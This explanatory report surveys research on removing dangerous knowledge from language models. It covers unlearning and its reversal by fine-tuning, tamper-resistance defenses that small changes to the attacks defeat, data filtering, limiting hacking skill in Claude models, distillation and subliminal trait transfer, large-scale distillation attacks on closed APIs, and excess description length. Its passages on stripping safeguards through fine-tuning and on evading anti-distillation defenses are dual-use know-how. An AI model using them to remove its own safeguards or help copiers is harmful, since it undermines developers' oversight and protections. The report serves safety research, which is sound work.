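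The methods did better on facts that the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays and then tried to remove them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so the model's accuracy was also below 35%. A model that had never been taught the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same recovery fine-tuning. RMU again left most of the information recoverable.

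Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. Researchers often test unlearning by teaching a model invented facts and then removing them. If Deeb and Roger are right, such a test may make a method look more durable than it would be on knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers usually want to remove.

The test could also fail if a model's facts were hidden separately, so that recovering some did not affect the others. To check this, the team built a model in which only some birthdays were hidden. They first trained it on all the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen. They then froze the first half and applied unlearning to the second, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays, compared with 82% on the others. Fine-tuning raised accuracy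 on the hidden birthdays back to 83%. The test can therefore uncover facts hidden quite selectively, at least in an artificial case.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

If fine-tuning can undo unlearning, a developer can try to prepare the model for it. Deeb and Roger express the goal as finding the unlearning method U that achieves

min over U of max over A of accuracy(A(U(θ))),

where A is an attack that tries to recover the removed facts, and accuracy is the score on facts the attacker didn't have. The developer wants the best possible attack to recover as little as possible. In practice, nobody can try every attack, so a test shows only how well the model withstands the ones it includes.

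One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), first disrupts the model's internal response to the unwanted material. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still does badly on that material after an attack. Another method, Representation Noising (RepNoise), pushes the model's internal responses to harmful questions toward random noise at every layer, aiming to leave nothing useful for fine-tuning to recover.

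The first results were encouraging. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) described TAR as the first method to withstand its demanding tests. The abstract says the safeguards survive hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, and the study also claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps in tests against 28 attacks. RepNoise's creators reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

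Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed how much these results depended on details of the tests. They first repeated the original RepNoise attacks with the same model, data and software, changing only the order of the training examples, which the original software had always kept the same. At two of the learning rates, the worst results across five runs in different random orders were almost as bad as those of the model without RepNoise.

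TAR had the same problem. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to hazardous biology, the defended model scored about 25% before fine-tuning, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated attacks from the original study, which had reported that two of them failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. When they ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR was applied.

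Other small changes also weakened the defenses. When Qi and colleagues replaced the training programs written by the defenses' creators with a standard one, fine-tuning undid both methods more reliably. Changing how the learning rate varied during training had a similar effect on TAR. The original study had already found that one common kind of fine-tuning largely defeated TAR, though it didn't emphasize this.

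TAR seems to have succeeded partly because the attackers' training was unstable. In some of the failed attacks, the first few adjustments were so large that they probably damaged the whole model. This makes the knowledge harder to recover with those training settings, but it doesn't mean the knowledge is gone.

Even the starting score of TAR's first version was misleading. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies, its accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45% without fine-tuning. TAR's creators had meanwhile found biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and they released a corrected version. Changing the format no longer raised the score, but the corrected version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

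The corrected version had also lost other skills. Its score fell from 65.7% to 55.0% on MMLU and from 74.4% to 4.8% on a set of grade-school math problems. The model also complied with more harmful requests outside the subject TAR was meant to restrict, perhaps because the extra training had weakened its tendency to refuse.

*Representation Noising* (2024) reports fragile results for its defense, RepNoise, in an appendix. The defense held for three passes through the attack data with one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), but failed after one pass with another seed and the same learning rate.

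Qi and colleagues compare such defenses to home safes rather than dismissing them as worthless. A safe's rating applies to a particular kind of burglar. One rated TL-15 should withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about resistance to fine-tuning, as long as it states which attacks it tested.

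### Results from 2026

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of defenses. It measured whether models altered by an outsider still refused harmful requests, rather than whether unlearning had removed knowledge. The team applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses, and tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. Scores ran from 0 for no useful harmful answers to 1 for complete and convincing ones. The team counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities isn't very dangerous.

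Every model failed against at least one attack, with a score above 0.74. TAR lowered Llama 3 8B's worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, but some came from answers in the wrong format. The team itself also applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

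Some defenses did help against weaker attacks. When the team limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a carefully adjusted version of a defense called Booster lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Another model's score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defenses might help keep users from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards, even if they can't stop a determined attacker.

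Newer methods may at least give more consistent results. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with a newer method, BECON, using three random seeds. In one test, where lower scores mean less harmful answers, RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. RepNoise did better on the first seed and BECON on the other two, so a study that used only one seed could have favored either method. In a second test, the two methods had almost the same average, but BECON's scores again varied far less.

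Few developers publish tests of this kind on their own models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that major developers have begun to use tamper-resistance techniques in released models, but that it remains uncertain how well these techniques work against real attacks.

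### Leaving material out

Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge by preventing the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each. One model learned from the full dataset. For others, the team replaced documents related to hazardous biology with different text, so that every model trained on the same amount.

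The team's filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each one contains the unwanted material. It removes those that score above a set threshold.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search flagged. That took out 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training, probably including many harmless ones.

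Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to hazardous biology, so the team kept only questions that three other models couldn't answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the model saw and judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the second version, and the team found no loss in general knowledge or reasoning.

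O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted learning the material for more than ten times as long as models with circuit breaking or a related defense.

Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology showed the difference even more clearly. It quickly undid circuit breaking, so the hazardous knowledge must already have been in the weights, where circuit breaking had only suppressed it. The same training did not bring out that knowledge in the filtered models because it was largely absent.

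O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the likely cost at about $200. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more.

Suitable data may be a bigger obstacle. The datasets and tests on hazardous subjects that the team used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous information would probably be harder to collect. But this obstacle shrinks if someone shares a good dataset, because others can then reuse it at little cost.

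### What filtering doesn't prevent

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models had missed particular facts in training, but they did well on this open-book test because they could still read a scientific passage and use it.

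Circuit breaking made the models worse at using relevant passages supplied to them, which partly made up for the weakness that filtering left. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also improved resistance to some other attacks. However, no combination resisted an attack in which the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passage.

How much this weakness matters depends on where the information comes from. If the model finds it with an ordinary web search, a person could have found it too, so the model may add little, although a model that can explain or combine difficult sources could still help. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the weakness may even be useful, because the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of restricted material.

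The team also tried teaching models false information about the filtered subject. This made them slightly slower to learn the real facts during fine-tuning, but it gave no clear advantage over filtering alone. It also often raised their scores on the hazard test, possibly because even false biology text familiarized them with the subject and helped them guess.

Filtering seems to work better on precise facts than on general behavior. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specialized facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. A model doesn't need precise facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it may need some exposure to such behavior to learn to avoid it. An earlier experiment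 that distilled small models on filtered data also suppressed specific capabilities.

It is still unclear how well filtering works on stronger models. O'Brien and colleagues studied models that were weaker than other open models of their size and had no chat training, and they used only question-and-answer tests. According to the forum post, nobody had rigorously studied how resistance to tampering changes with a model's size. There is reason for caution because OpenAI's gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without the same filtering.

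### Holding back hacking skill in Claude

Anthropic has tried to limit hacking skill in its commercial models, first by reducing it and then by not deliberately training it. When it announced Opus 4.7, Anthropic didn't explain how it had tried to reduce that skill or how well the attempt had worked. It also added filters to block dangerous requests, so it wasn't relying on the reduction alone. Outsiders can't download the weights to check whether fine-tuning would bring the skill back.

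Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. This is much weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn about software flaws from ordinary code and technical writing. The system card for Opus 5 mentions filtering the training data but not removing security material.

Anthropic tested the models without their safeguards. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the models had to find unknown flaws in open-source programs and turn them into exploits, or working attacks. In the Firefox and Chrome tests, the models had to exploit known flaws.

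| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Chrome: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Attack scenarios with several stages: share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

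Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. It produced about three-quarters as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 in the Chrome test, but less than a third as many in the OSS-Fuzz test.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 shows how much hacking skill can grow without deliberate training. Working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, and complete Chrome exploits rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes the increase to greater general ability. This is plausible because finding a flaw, like fixing a bug, requires reading code, working out what it should do and noticing where it could go wrong.

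Turning a flaw into an attack takes more specialized work, such as getting around the browser's protections. Leaving out cybersecurity training may therefore have held back exploitation more than discovery. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on some tests of other skills, and this similarity in general ability supports the explanation. But Mythos 5 is stronger overall, and the models differ in other ways. A fair test would compare Opus 5 with an otherwise identical model that had received cybersecurity training.

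The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller difference between the models. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to move from one machine to another. Opus 5 completed one of the attacks in 8 of 10 attempts, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. On a better-protected network, it got one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks. These networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may not have needed the difficult exploits that Mythos 5 was better at.

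Removing a skill like this is harder than removing facts about a narrow subject. Deeb and Roger's test can't easily measure whether unlearning has removed the skill, because programming doesn't divide into independent facts. Filtering out security articles would leave the ordinary code from which a model learns how programs work and fail. Removing enough of that code to prevent the model from finding flaws would probably make it much worse at programming.

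## What does a smaller public model inherit from the larger one behind it?

A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs inherits much of what appears in those outputs, as far as its size allows, and little else from the larger model. Developers mostly use this technique, called distillation, to turn expensive models into cheap, fast products. It also works as a restriction when the developer releases only the smaller model.

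### Two ways to copy a teacher

A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token can train the student to match them. If p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p_S(v) is the student's, training reduces

L_prob = Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

averaged over the positions in the text. The same measure would show how closely Jack Morris's gpt-oss-20b-base matches OpenAI's original base model.

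The other way is to collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student on them. For a prompt x and a written answer ŷ, training reduces

L_text = −log p_S(ŷ | x),

where p_S(ŷ | x) is the probability that the student would write that whole answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the teacher as the author of the examples. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, explain how the two are related. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities for every answer the teacher could give. There are far too many to add up, so one sampled answer stands in for all of them.

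A small example shows what gets lost. Suppose the text so far is "The animal howling in the forest was a".

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| coyote | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| teapot | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

If the teacher writes "wolf", L_text is −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51 for both students, so this example doesn't correct the probability Student B gives to "teapot". L_prob is 0 for Student A and about 0.99 for Student B. Enough written answers would provide the same information as the teacher's probabilities, since about 30 in 100 would be "dog". But a worked solution can run to thousands of tokens, and nobody can sample enough of them to cover everything the teacher might have written.

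Developers often train the smaller model on the larger one's written answers anyway, because matching its probabilities requires access to them and is difficult when the two models divide text into different tokens. Outsiders usually have to use written answers. Commercial APIs don't reveal the information that probability matching needs, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects.

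Another drawback of written answers is that the student always continues the teacher's text during training, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. Yan and colleagues had the student start some answers, cut them off at random points and had the teacher finish them. A little further training on the best of the completed answers improved the student's scores and made its answers shorter.

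### How much gets through

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the best-known early demonstration in January 2025. It released its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1, along with six smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school math students, R1 scored 79.8%. The smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

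DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter starting model, which then reached 47.0%. A model of that size could therefore learn much more from R1's solutions than it had found through its own trial and error. But R1 produced those solutions after a much larger reinforcement learning effort, so the model trained on them benefited from that work too.

Small models have since improved a great deal. Yan and colleagues, at Alibaba Cloud, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After training on 448,000 examples, the student scored 88.5% on AIME 2024, higher than R1, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. It also scored 83.3% on AIME 2025 and 68.4% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Not all of this ability came from gpt-oss, because the Qwen3 model was already capable before this training.

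The student's size still seems to limit what it can learn. Yan and colleagues collected 50,000 math solutions from the teacher at a low sampling temperature, which favors its most likely wording, and 50,000 at a higher one, which gives more varied answers. The varied solutions were harder for the student to learn but raised its scores on the two competitions by a further 1.4 and 4.2 points. Doubling the number of varied solutions added nothing on AIME 2024 and 2.8 points on AIME 2025. The team suggests that the student was running out of capacity, though training a larger student on the same solutions would test this more directly.

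The choice of prompts also affects what the student learns. Yan and colleagues prompted gpt-oss with math, code, science and instruction-following tasks, so the student had little chance to learn the teacher's other abilities.

A smaller public model can also outperform the larger one behind it, especially if the developer trained it later and on better data. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of Sonnet's lead to good distillation from versions of Opus.

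### Leaving a skill behind on purpose

Because a student model learns from its teacher's outputs, a developer can try to suppress a skill in the teacher before distilling it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models whose training they controlled. One model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and they tried to remove its Korean. Another had learned arithmetic, and they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For comparison, they trained similar models without the unwanted material.

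Their first experiment shows how little a model's answers reveal about its weights. They trained two students to match the probabilities of a teacher, the model that had never seen Korean. One student started as the original model, which knew Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly by the end. The team then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the teacher.

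A developer who wants to remove a skill normally has no such clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues made a substitute:

1. They applied an unlearning method to the finished model, which suppressed the skill.
2. They set up a new network of the same size with random weights.
3. They trained the new network to match the suppressed model's probabilities on ordinary training text.

The text in the third step can still include Korean. One of the unlearning methods, MaxEnt, trains the teacher to spread its probabilities evenly across possible next words when the text is Korean. The student copies these even probabilities, so it never learns which word comes next in Korean text.

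The students relearned the removed skills much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen the material. The results were worse when unlearning had suppressed the skill poorly in the teacher. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt got 80% of the addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. The teacher unlearned with RMU, another method, got 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

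Training a new network costs far more than unlearning alone. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, that damages the suppressed model instead of starting again:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN.

Here θ_suppressed is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the size of the noise. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the suppressed model to wipe out. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the damaged model to match the suppressed one. A higher α makes the skill harder to relearn but requires more repair. For Korean, an α of 0.2 helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

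At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The evidence is weaker for models that people actually use. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. But it lowered the model's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too briefly, using only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. At best, a student made this way is no harder to teach the skill than a model trained on filtered data.

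Companies that already distill their models could add unlearning beforehand with little extra compute. But the strongest results depend on erasing most or all of the student's old weights. Many small models, including the Qwen3 student, are pretrained before they learn from a teacher, so they may keep a skill from their own pretraining however well unlearning suppressed it in the teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

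A student model can sometimes pick up a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In one example, they instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student never received the instruction, but it became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model.

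One proposed explanation is that a model's tokens are entangled, so making "cat" more likely also slightly changes which numbers the model outputs. A student model built from the same model has the same entanglements, so training it to produce those numbers also makes "cat" more likely.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is fragile. The researchers repeated the experiment with several animals, using LoRA add-ons of different sizes (ranks). Before training, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers with an add-on of rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared.

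The effect also depended on the background instructions. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers was both trained and tested with Qwen's default instructions. When the test omitted them, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Cloud and colleagues had also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results too.

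Subliminal learning is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results, because their most resistant students started from random weights rather than from the teacher's starting model. Another difference is that Nief and colleagues tested preferences rather than abilities. A fondness for wolves may require only a small change to the model, while a skill such as translating Korean involves a great deal of information.

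### When outsiders do the copying

Anyone who can send a closed model enough requests can train another model on its outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of the company's terms.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
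|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with high confidence from account and network data. None had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

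Interconnects doubted that the copying was as important as Anthropic suggested. It considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. It estimated that the other two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. The open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion for fine-tuning. But training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A closed model can still help by grading those attempts, which is one of the uses Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

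The US government took a much stronger position in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of such campaigns and called distillation the core of their AI development. The advisory's details are less reliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and more than six months after R1.

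The agencies also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, but its summary does not name the company. Neither statement shows how much skill the copying transferred.

Fable 5's filters limit what someone training a copy on its answers can collect. If a classifier sends a hacking question to Opus 4.8, the copier gets Opus 4.8's answer instead of Fable 5's. Ordinary coding answers could still make the copy better at hacking, since Opus 5 became much better at it than Opus 4.8 without deliberate training. The copier also has no reason to collect refusals, so the copy may lack Claude's safeguards. Anthropic says another Chinese company, Zhipu, distilled the cybersecurity skills of leading US models.

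Developers have responded by making useful training data harder to collect. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts and shares what it finds with other companies. It also encrypts the reasoning that Claude produces before an answer. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, when a customer sends that encrypted reasoning back, the API now checks that nobody has altered the earlier conversation. The check applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to newer accounts on several other models. Some honest customers have to change software that edits or shortens long conversations as a result.

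Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that extracted reasoning tokens fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Student models trained on the remaining data could lose much less skill than these figures suggest, because a few thousand good examples can teach a model a lot. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that copiers can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct collection.

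As another defense, the US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers so that those answers make worse training data. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then unknowingly get worse answers, as could have happened under the hidden safeguard that Anthropic soon dropped from Fable 5.

### Teachers that outsiders never see

Outsiders now have no way to query the strongest models, so they can't copy them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Staff used both models heavily for coding, long tasks and generating data. If some of that data is used to train public models,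 those models could inherit skills from a model that no customer has used.

The gap seems to have grown since. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for a November Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

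Developers seldom explain how a public model relates to the ones they keep private. OpenAI said in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that it had trained its open-weight models with "techniques informed by" its most advanced internal models, including o3. That could mean distillation, in which case gpt-oss would have learned from o3's outputs. It could also mean only that OpenAI reused training methods it had developed for o3, in which case gpt-oss might have learned similar skills without training on o3's outputs.

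## How can recovering an old skill be told from teaching a new one?

The best sign that a model already had a skill is that very little training brings it out, because learning a skill usually takes far more information than starting to show one it already has. Scores after fine-tuning can't separate the two cases, since a model that regained a skill and one that just learned it may do equally well.

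Researchers look past the scores in three main ways.

| Measure | What the tester looks at | Sign that the skill was already there |
|---|---|---|
| Excess description length | How fast the model's error falls during fine-tuning | It falls after very few examples |
| Relearning speed | How many training steps the model needs | It needs far fewer than a control model that never had the skill |
| pass@k | Whether at least one of k attempts succeeds | The model sometimes succeeds before any fine-tuning |

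### Counting information in bits

Excess description length (EDL) measures how much generalizable information fine-tuning adds to a model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines it by treating the model as a tool for compressing answers.

Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same multiple-choice questions, but only Alice has the answers. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p, the shortest code for that answer has a length of

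−log₂ p bits.

If the model gives an answer a probability of 1, that answer takes 0 bits to send. If the model gives each of four options the same probability, the right one takes 2 bits. This code length is also the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

Alice sends the answers one by one:

1. She encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities and sends it.
2. She and Bob train their copies on that question and answer in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
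3. She encodes the next answer using the updated model, and they continue until she has sent them all.

Bob ends up with the same fine-tuned model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. But not every bit she sent improved the model. The finished model still doesn't predict new answers perfectly, so each new answer would cost some bits too. EDL subtracts that remaining cost:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test),

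where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Alice and Bob can go through the same examples again to improve the model. That may lower L_test, but Alice has nothing more to send, so the values of ℓᵢ stay the same.

A hypothetical example uses two models and 100 answers. Both models start with a loss of 2.0 bits, the loss from guessing among four options, and finish at 0.5 bits, or a probability of about 71% for the right answer.

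| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on successive examples | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.7, then 0.5 each time | Falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.5 |
| Total bits sent | 53.2 | 125 |
| Bits the finished model would need for 100 new answers | 50 | 50 |
| EDL | 3.2 bits | 75 bits |

Model A reached its final level after four examples, which suggests that it already had the skill, while Model B kept improving through all 100. Someone who tested the models only before and after fine-tuning would see no difference between them.

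EDL does not count memorization. If the answers are coin flips, each takes 1 bit to send, and new ones still take 1 bit after training, so EDL is zero even if the model memorizes every flip it has seen.

### Why an old skill needs so few bits

A model that already has a skill may only need to be shown which of its skills to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which a model could reasonably reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One worked example shows which kind of reply the tester wants. If the model gave eight kinds of reply equal probability, identifying the right one would take log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and those 3 bits could improve its answers to every later question.

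A model that lacks the skill has to learn all its parts. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified task made up of K separate concepts, each of which saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. After n random examples, the average EDL per example is about

EDL / n ≈ (KΔ / n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, this comes to 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. The figure is low at first because most test questions involve concepts the model hasn't seen, so what it has learned seldom helps. It falls later because new examples mostly repeat concepts the model already knows.

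When fine-tuning recovers an old skill, EDL per example falls from the start because the model learns most from the first few examples. A tester can therefore fine-tune copies of a model on datasets of different sizes and check whether EDL per example rises before it falls.

### Results from real models

Donoway and colleagues summarize a companion study of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The two patterns appeared in both arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and EDL fell almost to zero when the researchers shuffled the answers.

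In the most convincing experiment, the researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before measuring EDL on the main task. The main task had previously shown the pattern of teaching, but it now showed the pattern of elicitation, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers had supplied the earlier knowledge themselves, this is good evidence that EDL depends on what a model already knows.

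*Bits That Count* found the same contrast in reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large share of a model's best performance.

Researchers can also limit the information by limiting how many of the model's parameters can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is very little room for a new skill, so most of the improvement probably came from abilities the model already had. Part of the gap may also have come from the form of the answers, since a pretrained model can contain the information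 needed for an answer without giving it in the form a test expects.

The companion study also divided EDL by the number of trainable parameters. Small add-ons such as LoRA began to perform worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for old skills, but only above 1 bit per parameter for new ones. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theory that explains these thresholds.

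### When the bits mislead

Answer formats can distort EDL in either direction. Suppose a model can solve a math problem but writes "42" where the training data has "The answer is 42". The first few examples take extra bits to encode because of the wording, and EDL counts those bits as part of the skill. A model that can't solve the problem also learns the wording quickly, and its early drop in loss can look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format first.

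EDL also depends on the training method. A lower learning rate spreads the same improvement over more examples. If each of Model A's first four losses lasted for ten examples instead of one, its EDL would be 32 bits rather than 3.2, even though its performance at the start and end would be the same. Testers can therefore compare models fairly only if they train them in the same way.

Small EDL values are hard to measure because some questions are harder than others. If losses typically differ from their average by 1 bit, the total for 100 questions will typically be off by about 10 bits, three times Model A's EDL. A tester would have to average many runs with different examples to measure a value that small.

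EDL can also be low when a model has learned something new that few test questions require. A new rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of the test questions adds only about 0.02 bits per example. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous skill would need a test that concentrates on it.

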